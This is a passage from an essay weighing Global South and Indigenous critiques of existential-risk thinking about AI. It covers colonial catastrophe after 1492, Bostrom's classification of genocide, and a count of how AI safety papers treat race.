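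A government might accept this and still doubt that it could make any difference. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that some Global South countries and coalitions could, partly because such countries have shaped international rules before. They say that work on governing catastrophic AI risk has concentrated on the United States, China and Europe, and has underrated countries such as India. Encode Justice (2025), a youth organisation whose report had contributors from eight Global South countries, argues that leaving these countries out would let companies move to wherever the rules are weakest.

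*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), by Samuel Segun, Rachel Adams and colleagues, proposes an African AI safety institute, tests of AI systems in more than 25 African languages and an annual African Union forum on AI safety. But it begins with the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's economic and social harms, and much of its list of dangers is about elections, jobs and dependence on foreign technology. It uses "AI safety" for a wider set of problems than many American researchers do.

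Others give catastrophic risk low priority or omit it. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argues that recent international AI meetings have marginalised many of those countries' priorities. It praises the 2026 summit in India, the first held in the Global South, for focusing on those priorities. The South Centre's *AI and the Global South* (2026) concentrates on digital transformation, labour and industrial development.

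The Indian risk list from Aggarwal and colleagues also leaves out labour disruption and digital addiction, though they call these "some of the most existential threats posed by AI". They evidently use "existential" to cover a society losing its livelihoods as well as human extinction.

In *AI and the falling sky* (2024), Jecker, the Ghanaian philosopher Caesar Atuire and colleagues argue more directly against prioritizing extinction risk. They say the headline-grabbing fear of extinction draws attention away from sharing AI's risks and benefits fairly, and they warn of conflicts of interest when technology leaders direct the public debate.

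Much of this disagreement is about influence. A small country whose ministry has five people who understand AI could believe the catastrophic risk is real and still assign all five to welfare software and data protection, where their work is more likely to change something. India has a large technology industry and a market that AI companies want, so it can reasonably work on both present harms and catastrophic risk. Tombe and Kilungu, in *Priorities for Africa*, say that African countries are more exposed to AI's harms and have little influence over global rules. They recommend stronger regional and national responses.

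### Does it matter who is worried?

A person's background can affect how much we should trust her warning, but not whether the danger is real. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that some technology is dangerous, and then a group of experts raises the alarm. If these experts would raise it 80% of the time when there was danger and 10% when there was none, your estimate should rise to about 30%. If they are anxious and would raise it 60% of the time even without danger, your estimate should rise only to about 6.6%. Their bias makes the alarm weak evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than you thought before.

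The same discount applies to people who say there is nothing to fear. Richards and colleagues include a Google vice president, whose company would benefit if regulators shared their doubts about extinction. Their argument that AI systems depend on people for electricity and hardware is still worth examining. It would be weaker if robots could run power stations and chip factories, which engineers can check regardless of who makes the argument.

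Majority opinion is also a poor guide to whether AI will wipe us out, as Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* remarks about Politico's poll.

Background influences which dangers people see, and a White researcher might have gone years without noticing the problem that Buolamwini found. But the error rates she reported would have been equally good evidence if a White man had measured them.

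## What do Indigenous scholars mean by having already lived through catastrophe?

Many Indigenous scholars argue that colonisation has already put their peoples through what others now fear from climate change, including mass death, forced relocation and the collapse of the ecosystems they depended on. They add that the catastrophe has not ended. The best-known texts come mostly from North America and are about the environment, but critics have since used them to argue against research on existential risk.

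### The deaths after 1492

Nobody counted the people of the Americas before Europeans arrived. The Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, but the first thorough census there dates from 1568, after several epidemics. Historians therefore estimate the earlier population from tribute records, reported army sizes, the remains of houses and how many people the land could feed. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) combined 119 published estimates for seven regions in every possible way. The median was 60.5 million people in 1492, and half of the results fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million. They estimate that about 90% of these people died over the next century, leaving some 6 million. The Black Death killed a much smaller share of Europeans.

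These totals are disputed. An often-quoted older estimate is 40 to 41 million, while the anthropologist Henry Dobyns estimated 112 million. For the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, estimates based on the same friar's report range from 60,000 to 8 million. Koch and colleagues weighted every study equally without judging its quality, so their figure summarizes the dispute but doesn't settle it. Two other reconstructions that climate modellers use start from about 41 million people, of whom 65% or 76% die by 1600. The death toll could therefore be about 27 million or twice that, but most of the population dies in all three reconstructions.

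Historians also disagree about the causes of the deaths. Koch and colleagues attribute most of them to diseases that were new to the Americas and often spread ahead of the Europeans. War, slavery and hunger also killed many people. The cause matters for blame because people choose to enslave others but can spread a disease without intending to.

Governments chose the later removals too. In 1838 a militia marched about 850 Potawatomi people from Indiana to what is now Kansas, and more than 40 of them died on the way, most of them children. Whyte's (2018) short essay describes how the United States forced some Potawatomi to move about 1,000 miles, from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains, where they had to adjust quickly to a different climate and ecosystem. Settlers then turned the land into private property, mined it and drilled it for oil. Boarding schools cut children off from their families'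 history and knowledge. Bad farming practices left the soil vulnerable to drought, which led to the Dust Bowl of the 1930s.

### A present their ancestors would have dreaded

Kyle Whyte is a philosopher and a member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, whose ancestors the United States removed from their homelands. He develops the argument more fully in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, also from 2018. (The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which humans have transformed the planet.) Whyte observes that films, novels and political speeches often portray climate change as a fall from a stable present into a terrible future. He says that, because of colonialism, Indigenous peoples have already endured all the hardships that non-Indigenous people dread most: ecosystem collapse, the loss of species, economic crash, drastic relocation and cultural disintegration.

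He supports this partly by changing what counts as a loss. When a people can no longer reach a plant or animal that matters to them, it can affect them much as the species' extinction would, even if the species is thriving elsewhere. The Potawatomi botanist Robin Kimmerer likewise treats the move to Kansas and Oklahoma as a change of climate. She describes today's warming as déjà vu, because her people must once again adapt to a climate that others have forced on them.

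Whyte then asks how his ancestors would see the present. He draws on the word *aanikoobijigan*, which means both ancestor and descendant in the language of the Anishinaabe, the group of Great Lakes peoples that includes the Potawatomi. In what he calls spiralling time, people live alongside past and future relatives and imagine their advice. He thinks Anishinaabe people living when the United States was founded would have taken a description of today for a horror story, because their descendants have so little control over their own lives. He guesses that they would be less struck by the missing plants and animals than by the lower standing of women and the lack of trust and consent between peoples. He admits that this is speculation and that his ancestors had many flaws.

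Many of today's settlers live in what their ancestors would have considered a fantasy. For centuries the French, British and Americans could not dominate the Great Lakes peoples and had to negotiate with them. They would have been delighted by a future in which they no longer had to. Whyte thinks some sympathisers overlook this and see themselves as heroes who can still rescue Indigenous people without giving up any of the advantages they inherited.

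His view of climate change itself is fairly conventional. In the shorter essay he calls fears of ecological catastrophe "warranted" and climate change "bad, but not unprecedented". He adds that colonisation created some of the danger. The United States made some communities in the Arctic and on the Gulf of Mexico give up a more mobile life and settle permanently on small islands, so they now face relocation as the sea rises.

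Whyte goes too far in the shorter essay when he writes that he has not yet seen any settler imagine a climate future more ecologically dire than what Indigenous peoples have already endured. His longer essay mentions growing talk that climate change could contribute to the extinction of all humans, which would be worse.

### How a crisis can excuse harm

In *Against Crisis Epistemology* (2020), Whyte describes "crisis epistemology" as a way of understanding the world that makes a present threat seem entirely new. People who think this way assume that the past has few useful lessons and that, because they must act quickly, harm to others is unfortunate but acceptable.

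Several of his examples come from American history. In the nineteenth century, intensive farming exhausted soils in Europe and North America. To get fertiliser, companies forced Chinese labourers and others to dig guano (bird droppings) in South America in terrible conditions. An American law of 1856 allowed citizens to seize any guano island that no other government held. During the Cold War, the United States built dams that flooded Indigenous land, because it believed it needed the power and irrigation to withstand the Soviet Union. In the 1950s, one of these dams submerged Celilo Falls, a major Indigenous fishery in Oregon. A US senator thanked "our Indian friends" for their "great donation", though some of them had lost the only way of life they had known.

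Whyte thinks people now use climate change in the same way. In the 1990s, a Dutch foundation and Uganda's wildlife authority planted trees at Mount Elgon to offset emissions from Dutch power companies. Whyte cites the Indigenous leaders Victoria Tauli-Corpuz and Aqqaluk Lynge, who report that the wildlife authority violently expelled the Benet people who lived there, and that park rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004. The project's coordinators said it had improved local people's lives. The Site C dam in British Columbia was meant to supply clean power, but it left some First Nations without a market for their own renewable energy projects. Whyte also quotes a member of the protest group Extinction Rebellion who said in 2020, "We don't have time to argue about social justice."

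People who believe a problem is new can also overlook useful experience. The United States has been moving Indigenous peoples since the nineteenth century, with disputes each time over who decides, who pays and who ends up with the land. Yet American news reports and officials have described the resettlement of Indigenous communities from eroding coasts as the first of its kind. A government that believes this is unlikely to consult the people who remember earlier relocations.

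Whyte proposes an alternative he calls an epistemology of coordination, in which people judge a situation by the relationships between those involved, above all whether they care for one another, ask for consent and return what they are given. Groups with such relationships can respond to sudden change together. For example, when the US government moved many Indigenous families to large cities in the mid-twentieth century, some women ran households where newcomers from different tribes could find a bed, a meal, healing and news from home. Whyte calls that relocation an actual crisis, so he isn't saying that crises are always excuses.

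These cases show that people have used emergencies to justify serious harm to Indigenous peoples, and that some still do. They don't show how often urgency leads to harm, because Whyte chose cases where it did. American Samoa kept out the 1918 influenza by quickly restricting ships, and Samoans helped by patrolling the shore, so speed and cooperation can go together. Where they can't, Whyte's approach has a serious drawback. He accepts that trust takes time to build and that the environment may not recover in the meantime.

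### Is the catastrophe over?

These writers disagree about when the catastrophe happened and whether it is still going on. The Anishinaabe literary scholar Grace Dillon, who coined the term "Indigenous futurisms" for science fiction and other art about Indigenous futures, wrote in 2012: "The Native Apocalypse, if contemplated seriously, has already taken place." Lempert, in *Generative Hope in the Postapocalyptic Present*, takes her to mean that for many Indigenous peoples the worst of the damage is in the past, though it continues to affect them. A character in *Moon of the Crusted Snow*, a novel by the Anishinaabe writer Waubgeshig Rice, makes a similar point in a passage quoted by NiCHE, a Canadian network of environmental historians: "Our world isn't ending. It already ended." She adds that her people have had apocalypse "over and over".

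Lempert, an anthropologist who has made films with Aboriginal Australians, thinks it matters whether people call the present a dystopia. To him, a dystopia is an end stage beyond any reasonable hope of justice, whereas people who have survived an apocalypse can begin again. In 2015 an Australian television documentary portrayed remote Aboriginal communities as miserable and without a future. At the time, Western Australia was planning to stop funding more than half of its 274 Aboriginal communities, which in practice meant closing them. Closing communities is easier if voters think they are hopeless. Whyte uses the word "dystopia" but also writes about people finding ways to survive it, so he and Lempert differ more over the word than over Indigenous people's prospects.

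In *On the Importance of a Date, or Decolonizing the Anthropocene* (2017), Heather Davis and Zoe Todd, a Métis scholar, compare colonisation to the shock wave of an earthquake, one long process that is now reaching the countries that began it. They wanted geologists to date the Anthropocene from 1610, when carbon dioxide in an Antarctic ice core reached a low point. The geographers Simon Lewis and Mark Maslin had proposed this date, arguing that so many people had died in the Americas that forests grew back over their fields and took carbon out of the air. A later study by Koch and colleagues, including Lewis and Maslin, estimated that this regrowth accounted for about 3.5 parts per million of a fall of 7 to 10, so the rest of the fall needs other explanations.

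The geologists then working on the Anthropocene's start date preferred the mid-twentieth century, when nuclear fallout and plastics spread around the world. Davis and Todd objected that this date makes all of humanity look equally responsible, whereas a 1610 date would draw attention to colonialism. They said that they were not geologists and that their reasons were political. In 2024 geologists rejected a proposal for an epoch starting in the 1950s, so the Anthropocene has no official start date. Davis and Todd's historical argument doesn't depend on one. They also say that the scale of destruction has grown "exponentially", so they see something new in the present, which Whyte stresses much less.

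The Dakota scholar Kim TallBear sees an opportunity in the same process. In her keynote lecture *A Sharpening of the Already Present*, TallBear (2020) said that the present is "not quite everyone's apocalypse" because some peoples have already survived one. In a later essay, quoted in *Sharpening our moral clarity* (Ivakhiv, 2022), she argued that the violence the United States first used against Indigenous and Black people is now reaching a wider population at home. She hopes that more people will therefore recognise it as wrong and find it harder to deny the genocides. Ivakhiv agrees with much of this but thinks American scholars focus too much on the United States, since Japan, China and Russia also built empires.

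Some Brazilian writers think the worst may still be coming. The philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro, neither of them Indigenous, argued in *The Ends of the World* that the world of Indigenous Americans ended five centuries ago and that others could learn from how they lived on afterwards. But in a 2014 paper with the French philosopher Bruno Latour, they described Indigenous Americans as facing what looked like the "final offensive" in a five-hundred-year war. Whyte quotes the paper as one example of work by allies that worries him. He objects to stories in which Indigenous peoples have steadily declined and are about to disappear, partly because such stories leave outsiders to save them. A warning that a people may be destroyed can still be accurate, and Whyte does not show that this one was wrong.

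In *Ideas to Postpone the End of the World* (2019), Ailton Krenak, a writer from the Krenak people of south-eastern Brazil, recalls being asked how Indigenous people would cope with Brazil's political turn. He replied that they had been resisting for 500 years and that he was more worried about how White people would escape. However, he doesn't treat his own people as safe. In 2015 a mining company's dam collapsed and sent toxic waste down the Doce river, which the Krenak regard as their grandfather.

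### History, the normal state of things, and what survivors know

The strongest part of this argument is its historical claim that many Indigenous peoples have already lost most of their members, their land or their way of life to colonisation. The evidence for this is very good, and someone can accept it while rejecting the rest of the argument. The losses came at different times. Disease had devastated central Mexico by 1568, while the Great Lakes peoples remained powerful for much longer. None of these writers concludes that new dangers are unreal, and that conclusion wouldn't follow from the history.

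Whyte also objects to describing climate change as the moment when things will start to go wrong. That description treats the present as a good state to preserve, but many Indigenous people are trying to get away from it. The Menominee of Wisconsin, for example, once lived across about 10 million acres and now have a reservation roughly a fiftieth of that size. A climate plan that kept every community's land exactly as it is would spare their neighbours a loss but return none of the land the Menominee have already lost. This is a claim about justice, so death counts can't prove or disprove it, but it shows that "preventing catastrophe" can mean protecting an existing inequality.

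The claim that survivors know something useful is harder to judge. The Menominee have a good case. They set up a timber business in the 1850s to make a living on the little land they had left, and their forest is still rich in plants and animals. Their college also organises conferences and research on climate change. Whyte objects to outsiders collecting such knowledge for their own benefit and treating Indigenous peoples as a resource for the advancement of humanity.

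Experience of one catastrophe may also be of limited help in another. Davis and Todd point out that many Indigenous societies used to cope with changes in climate by moving, but borders and treaty boundaries now prevent this. If wild rice shifts north as the weather warms, the people who harvest it can't simply follow. The Anishinaabe writer Leanne Simpson, whom Whyte quotes, says that her people have always been able to adapt but that their stories and oral tradition can't keep up with how fast things are changing now.

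Criticism also comes from within Native American studies. Taylor, in *Indigenous Interruptions in the Anthropocene* (2020), warns against casting Indigenous people as perfect victims or as ecological warriors who will save everyone else. She cites the Comanche critic Paul Chaat Smith, who compared the appeal of the ecological Indian to a painkiller, and the scholar Arturo Arias, who argues that industry has permanently damaged Indigenous communities' close relationship with the land. If Arias is right, the catastrophe also destroyed some of the knowledge that others hope to learn from its survivors.

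## Does that argument apply to AI and to human extinction?

The argument applies well to how researchers define and rank AI catastrophes, but less well to extinction. Colonisation destroyed whole peoples while humanity survived, and a definition of catastrophe based only on humanity as a whole can exclude this. Extinction, however, would kill every Indigenous person along with everyone else.

### How Bostrom classified genocide

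The critics mainly object to a classification in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), the paper that made "existential risk" a technical term. It sorts examples of risks into a grid of six boxes by scope (how many people are in danger) and intensity (how badly each of them would suffer). A risk is endurable if people could recover from the damage or find ways to cope, and terminal if it would kill them or leave them permanently unable to live the sort of life they aspire to.

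| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

"Local" covers any group smaller than humanity, so the destruction of a people is local even if they lived across half a continent. Bostrom remarked that genocide had annihilated several "Indian nations", and he gave permanent enslavement as another example of a local terminal harm. He wrote that a ten-year Nazi-style empire would be endurable for humanity but could be terminal for the ethnic groups it persecuted.

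Bostrom added that "endurable" did not mean acceptable or unimportant. But he called even the worst past disasters, including two world wars and the Black Death, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. The deaths in the Americas after 1492 are hard to describe this way. Koch and colleagues' central estimates imply that about 54 million people died over a century, when the world had perhaps 500 million people. That is roughly one person in ten, or one in twenty if the toll was half as large.

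### Does genocide limit what humanity can become?

Joshua Schuster, who studies American literature, and Derek Woods criticised Bostrom's grid in their book *Calamity Theory*. In the first chapter, *Endgame Philosophy* (Schuster and Woods, 2021), they argue that genocide fits Bostrom's own definition of an existential risk because it permanently limits humanity's potential. Its perpetrators want to eliminate some ways of being human for ever and to redefine who counts as human. Schuster and Woods add that no political system or technology reliably prevents genocide, so it threatens everyone.

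Whether they are right depends on what "potential" means. If it means what humanity could achieve with advanced technology, other people can do what the dead would have done. If it includes the variety of ways people live, every genocide permanently reduces it, because nobody can replace a language that has no speakers left. But Bostrom's definition also requires that potential be reduced "drastically", which is a bigger obstacle to the objection. The loss of one people among thousands is total for its members but removes only a small part of that variety. The objection would be stronger if its example were a regime that imposed one way of life on the whole world, but Bostrom's definition already covers such a regime if it is permanent.

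Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, describes a later version of Bostrom's grid, in which an existential risk affects all future generations as well as everyone alive. This doesn't cleanly separate extinction from genocide, because genocide also takes away a people's future generations. Defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone would separate them, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that this would leave out other cases of interest, such as a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove.

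Schuster and Woods also accuse researchers of existential risk of ignoring what others know about genocide. Bostrom complained in 2013 that an academic database contained 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. When Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020, they found 2,103 on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. Some of the genocide papers would be useful to people who worry about AI. Historians of genocide study how leaders get ordinary officials and soldiers to take part in mass killing, and a dictator with an automated army would need far fewer of these people.

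Bostrom identifies the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, as the first existential risk that humans created. Schuster and Woods, drawing on Whyte, object that treating the present as unprecedented belittles what Indigenous peoples have learned about survival. Both claims can be true, because no earlier weapon could plausibly have killed everyone, and people who have lived through the end of their own society may still know things that nuclear strategists don't.

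### Are AI's harms in the Global South already existential?

Singh and Vale argue that the military, economic and environmental dangers they describe already match those of superintelligence in "magnitude and moral significance". They think researchers look for a single huge disaster, such as an asteroid strike, and neglect how several smaller hazards can add up for poorly protected people. For example, software that replaces call-centre workers might cause temporary hardship in a country with unemployment insurance and destitution in one without it.

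They are right that vulnerability matters as much as the hazard. But a danger is existential for a group only if the group could not recover from it, and people usually can recover from unemployment. Their evidence also doesn't show that the harms are equal in magnitude. AI weapons do real damage, but nobody has counted it properly, and AI still produces only a small share of the world's electronic waste.

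Whether present harms or extinction risk is larger also depends on how likely extinction is. More than six billion people live in the Global South, and extinction would kill them all. If its probability were 1%, the expected number of deaths there would be more than 60 million. At one in a million, it would be about 6,000, and present harms might well be larger. Their claim about moral significance could hold at either probability, since someone may think it worse to profit knowingly from harm today than to take a small risk of a much greater harm.

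Singh and Vale's second argument uses a category from Bostrom's later work, "flawed realisation", in which humanity develops advanced technology but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. They say a future should count as flawed if humanity avoids a hostile superintelligence, or even builds a benevolent one, but causes ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable people in the process. This argument is more persuasive, because a world in which billions of people were permanently miserable would surely have lost much of its potential. But present harms would be existential in this sense only if they were leading to an inequality that nobody could undo. The claim that they are is a prediction as hard to test as those about superintelligence.

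### Is the fear of AI partly about race?

Syed Mustafa Ali, a researcher at Britain's Open University, is more suspicious of the fear itself. His paper *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”* (2019) starts from what the religion scholar Robert Geraci called "Apocalyptic AI", popular books in which robotics and AI researchers promise that intelligent machines will bring paradise and that people will eventually move their minds into machines. Ali uses "White Crisis" to mean a time when non-White people challenge White dominance and many White people feel threatened. One of his examples is Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color*, a 1920 American book that warned of a threat to White supremacy.

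Ali argues that Europeans once justified colonial rule by treating other peoples as less than human. Now that others contest this, he thinks transhumanists, who want to use technology to surpass human limits, would restore the old gap by placing a mostly White group above ordinary humans. He argues that warnings of extinction also help preserve White dominance, because they cast White experts as the people who will save everyone else. He says that White Crisis contributes to this way of thinking but is not its only cause, and that the strategy may be merely rhetorical. *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (Ali, 2024) develops the argument further and sketches a stance of opposition to AI.

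His evidence includes the makeup of the field and a 2017 British issue of *Wired* about the end of the world, which pictured six people, all White Europeans, who were "here to save us". He also traces a religious history. Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk, expected a new spiritual age and identified the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist, and Columbus held similar views about the end of the world.

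This shows that a narrow group led the early discussion and that its hopes were related to older religious ones. It doesn't show that racial anxiety makes people fear AI. A study could test that by asking the same people about both, but Ali doesn't report one. His account also fits badly with the facts that fear of extinction by AI is common far beyond the people who write about it, and that the Chinese scientists Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng Yi signed the 2023 extinction statement. Ali says the plausibility of an AI apocalypse should be judged politically rather than scientifically, but politics can't settle whether people could control a much more capable system.

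### Does AI safety research leave out racism?

In the preprint *Whose Safety?* (2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro make a similar argument about race, but they test part of it. They build on the Jamaican writer and philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued in 2003 that modern Western culture treats one kind of person, the White middle-class man, as if he represented all human beings, and so mistakes his well-being for everyone's. Silva and Oduro think AI safety makes the same mistake when it counts a loss of control over AI as a catastrophe but racism as mere bias.

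In their view, anti-Blackness, the racism directed at Black people and the institutions built on it, is itself catastrophic, because it justified slavery and colonialism and still leads societies to accept Black deaths. History supports calling it catastrophic. Slave ships left Africa with about 12.5 million captives, and nearly two million of them died during the crossing. Calling a biased AI system part of the same catastrophe is a further claim. It may explain well where the bias comes from, but it doesn't measure how much harm the system does.

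For their test, Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else. A second pass removed papers for which safety or ethics was only a side issue. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers.

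| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Total, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Mention race at all | 8 papers | 442 papers |
| Treat race as a central or substantial topic | 2 papers | 252 papers |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 papers | 77 papers |

Of the eight safety papers that mention race, six do so only because it was a label in their data. One of the other two is about a method for interpreting image generators, and the other is about what Indigenous ways of thinking imply for controlling artificial general intelligence.

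These numbers follow partly from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, and safety as research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. They classified work on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treated the bias mainly as a safety problem. A paper on whether a chatbot gave worse legal advice to Black users would therefore nearly always count as ethics, even if the advice hurt them badly. If we counted both fields as AI safety, about 4% of papers (254 of 6,408) would deal substantially with race, instead of 0.1%.

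The figure for harm to people also depends on how that harm was defined. An abstract that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning harm to people, so a paper about preventing an engineered pandemic could appear to ignore it.

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the result for race is partly true by construction. They say they chose the narrow definition because AI companies use it to decide when to act, and they offer three checks that they think do not depend on it. One is how often safety papers mention race, but this still depends on which papers they classed as safety. Another is the vocabulary that authors use. Only 3 of the 254 papers that deal substantially with race describe racial harm in the language of safety, though this may just be because "bias" and "fairness" are the usual words for it.

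The remaining check, which compares where the papers appear, is the most independent. About 8% of papers at the three ethics conferences deal substantially with race, compared with 0.06% at the four machine-learning conferences where most safety work appears. The machine-learning conferences mainly publish technical work unrelated to race, so a low share is unsurprising, but that share barely rose as safety research grew.

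In the most troubling cases, several of the papers found that measures meant to make AI safer, such as toxic-language filters and training models to behave well, harmed speakers of African American English. The papers presented these results as ethics research, and most appeared outside the machine-learning conferences, so an engineer who read only safety papers could easily miss the harm.

Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophes that concern AI safety researchers are the ones that would reach Wynter's privileged "Man". Their own count complicates this, because the conferences published little direct research on catastrophe for any group. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about keeping control of AI systems, deception by AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most were about understanding, attacking or training models, which researchers may do with catastrophe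 in mind but which can also just make a product better.

The count has other weaknesses. The language model was given only titles and abstracts, so it missed any discussion of race in the rest of the papers. A second model usually gave the same answers, and an author checked the cases where the two differed, but nobody checked for mistakes that both models made.

### What Indigenous writers have said about AI

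Some Indigenous scholars have written about AI directly. In 2020 the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group published a position paper that includes essays, artworks, poems and design guidelines. One essay, by the Māori scholar Hēmi Whaanga, is titled *AI: A New (R)Evolution or the New Colonizer for Indigenous Peoples?* Another scholar, Rangi Matamua, had asked that question at a meeting of cultural and technological experts in New Zealand.

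Whaanga mainly fears that AI will make the world more uniform. At least half of the world's languages, many of them Indigenous, may be at risk of dying out by the end of the century, and he thinks a people that loses its language loses its history and ultimately its power. He also observes that the many declarations on AI refer to benefits for humanity but rarely to Indigenous rights. He wants Indigenous peoples to help write the rules for AI so that it can serve their languages and knowledge.

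The loss of a language can feel like a catastrophe that has already happened, as it can in New Zealand. About 90% of Māori schoolchildren could speak Māori in 1913, but fewer than 5% could in 1975, after schools had discouraged or punished its use for decades. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, asked people to record themselves reading Māori phrases. Roughly 2,500 people contributed about 300 hours of speech in ten days, which the broadcaster used to build speech-recognition software. It kept control of the recordings and wrote a licence meant to ensure that Māori benefit from their use. Its staff later criticised OpenAI for training a speech model on about 1,400 hours of Māori without Māori consent. The dispute is over who controls AI that could help the language survive.

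The position paper also claims that developers who think they are building a tool are really building a relationship (quoted in Kim, Kalender and colleagues, 2025, *The Cloud Weaving Model for AI development*). It warns that a purely Western, practical approach could at worst make people's relationship with AI like that of master and slave. This view is in tension with that of many AI safety researchers, who want people to keep firm control over powerful systems. Indigenous history gives those researchers some support, since the United States removed many Great Lakes peoples once it no longer had to negotiate with them.

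### Is extinction different in kind?

Most of the hope in Indigenous writing about catastrophe depends on survivors. The Menominee could build a timber business on their remaining land because some Menominee were still alive, and Whyte's idea of living alongside one's ancestors and descendants requires descendants. If humans went extinct, nobody could return land, pay compensation or revive a language. People who care about Indigenous futures therefore have a strong reason to prevent extinction, even if they have no interest in space travel or superintelligence.

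The philosopher Derek Parfit made a different case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. With today's population of about 8.2 billion, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people and the second would kill 82 million more. Parfit thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. But he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and humanity might continue for as long as a billion years.

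Parfit's conclusion depends on counting the loss of people who would otherwise have been born. Someone who thinks an event can be bad only for people who exist would say that the second war is worse mainly because of the extra 82 million deaths. The conclusion also depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If that were the chance of extinction in every century, humanity would last only about five more centuries on average, so preventing one disaster would add far less than a billion years to humanity's future unless the later risks also fell.

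For its victims, genocide can be as complete as extinction. Shanawdithit, the last known member of the Beothuk people of Newfoundland, died in 1829, though some Mi'kmaq people say they have Beothuk ancestors. If she was the last, no Beothuk remained to rebuild. Her people's end differed from human extinction because outsiders survived, including some who had taken Beothuk land. Their survival matters a great deal for the future of humanity, but it could hardly have consoled her.

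### Does a word for scope become a ranking?

A term can describe how many people an event affects without indicating how much the event matters. The 2009 influenza was a pandemic and the 2014 to 2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa was an epidemic, but Ebola was far more likely to kill the people it infected. Similarly, somebody could call a genocide "local" and still think that stopping it was the most urgent task in the world. This is a good defence of Bostrom's grid, and his remark that endurable risks can be very serious suggests that he had this defence in mind.

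Critics can answer that the people who use these terms often do rank harms. According to the podcast The Good Robot, Schuster and Woods object to the assumption that genocides are less important than mass extinctions. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb that people should maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster, though he accepted that there were other moral goals. Schuster and Woods report that in his 2013 paper he wrote, under a graph of world population, that calamities such as the Holocaust "scarcely register". Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He replied that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Extinction would have that effect on any problem, but this isn't a reason to neglect problems while people are alive.

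One response is to broaden the meaning of "existential." In the third chapter of their book, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods point out that existentialist philosophers used the word for the experience of living a precarious, mortal life. On this view, reducing existential risk means confronting particular suffering, such as the suffering caused by colonialism and racism. A review by the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective found the comparison with existentialism fruitful but called the shared word a coincidence. A word can have two technical meanings, so the older existentialist meaning doesn't show that Bostrom misused the term.

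Widening the meaning of "existential" would also make it harder to choose a remedy. A family that has wrongly lost its benefits needs an appeal and compensation, but neither would be any use after extinction, which can only be prevented. And if every grave harm were called existential, more governments could claim emergency powers to deal with it, which Whyte warns against.

That warning applies to extinction as well. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the research field, uses the term "response risk" for the danger that measures against existential risk will do more harm than good. For example, worldwide surveillance to stop anyone from building dangerous AI would probably do the most harm to people the police already watch. The paper recommends that researchers state their moral assumptions, include people with different views and make their judgements more democratic. These changes would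 be useful even if the risk of extinction is high, because people who have suffered from earlier emergency measures are well placed to spot the dangers of new ones.

Definitions matter most when companies act on them. Silva and Oduro report that most AI developers' safety frameworks require action when a model could help with weapons or cyber-attacks, or might escape control, but not when it discriminates against Black users in housing or criminal justice. The two exceptions they found are Cohere's framework, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use, and NVIDIA's, which sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee for review. Both companies included discrimination without having to call it an existential risk.
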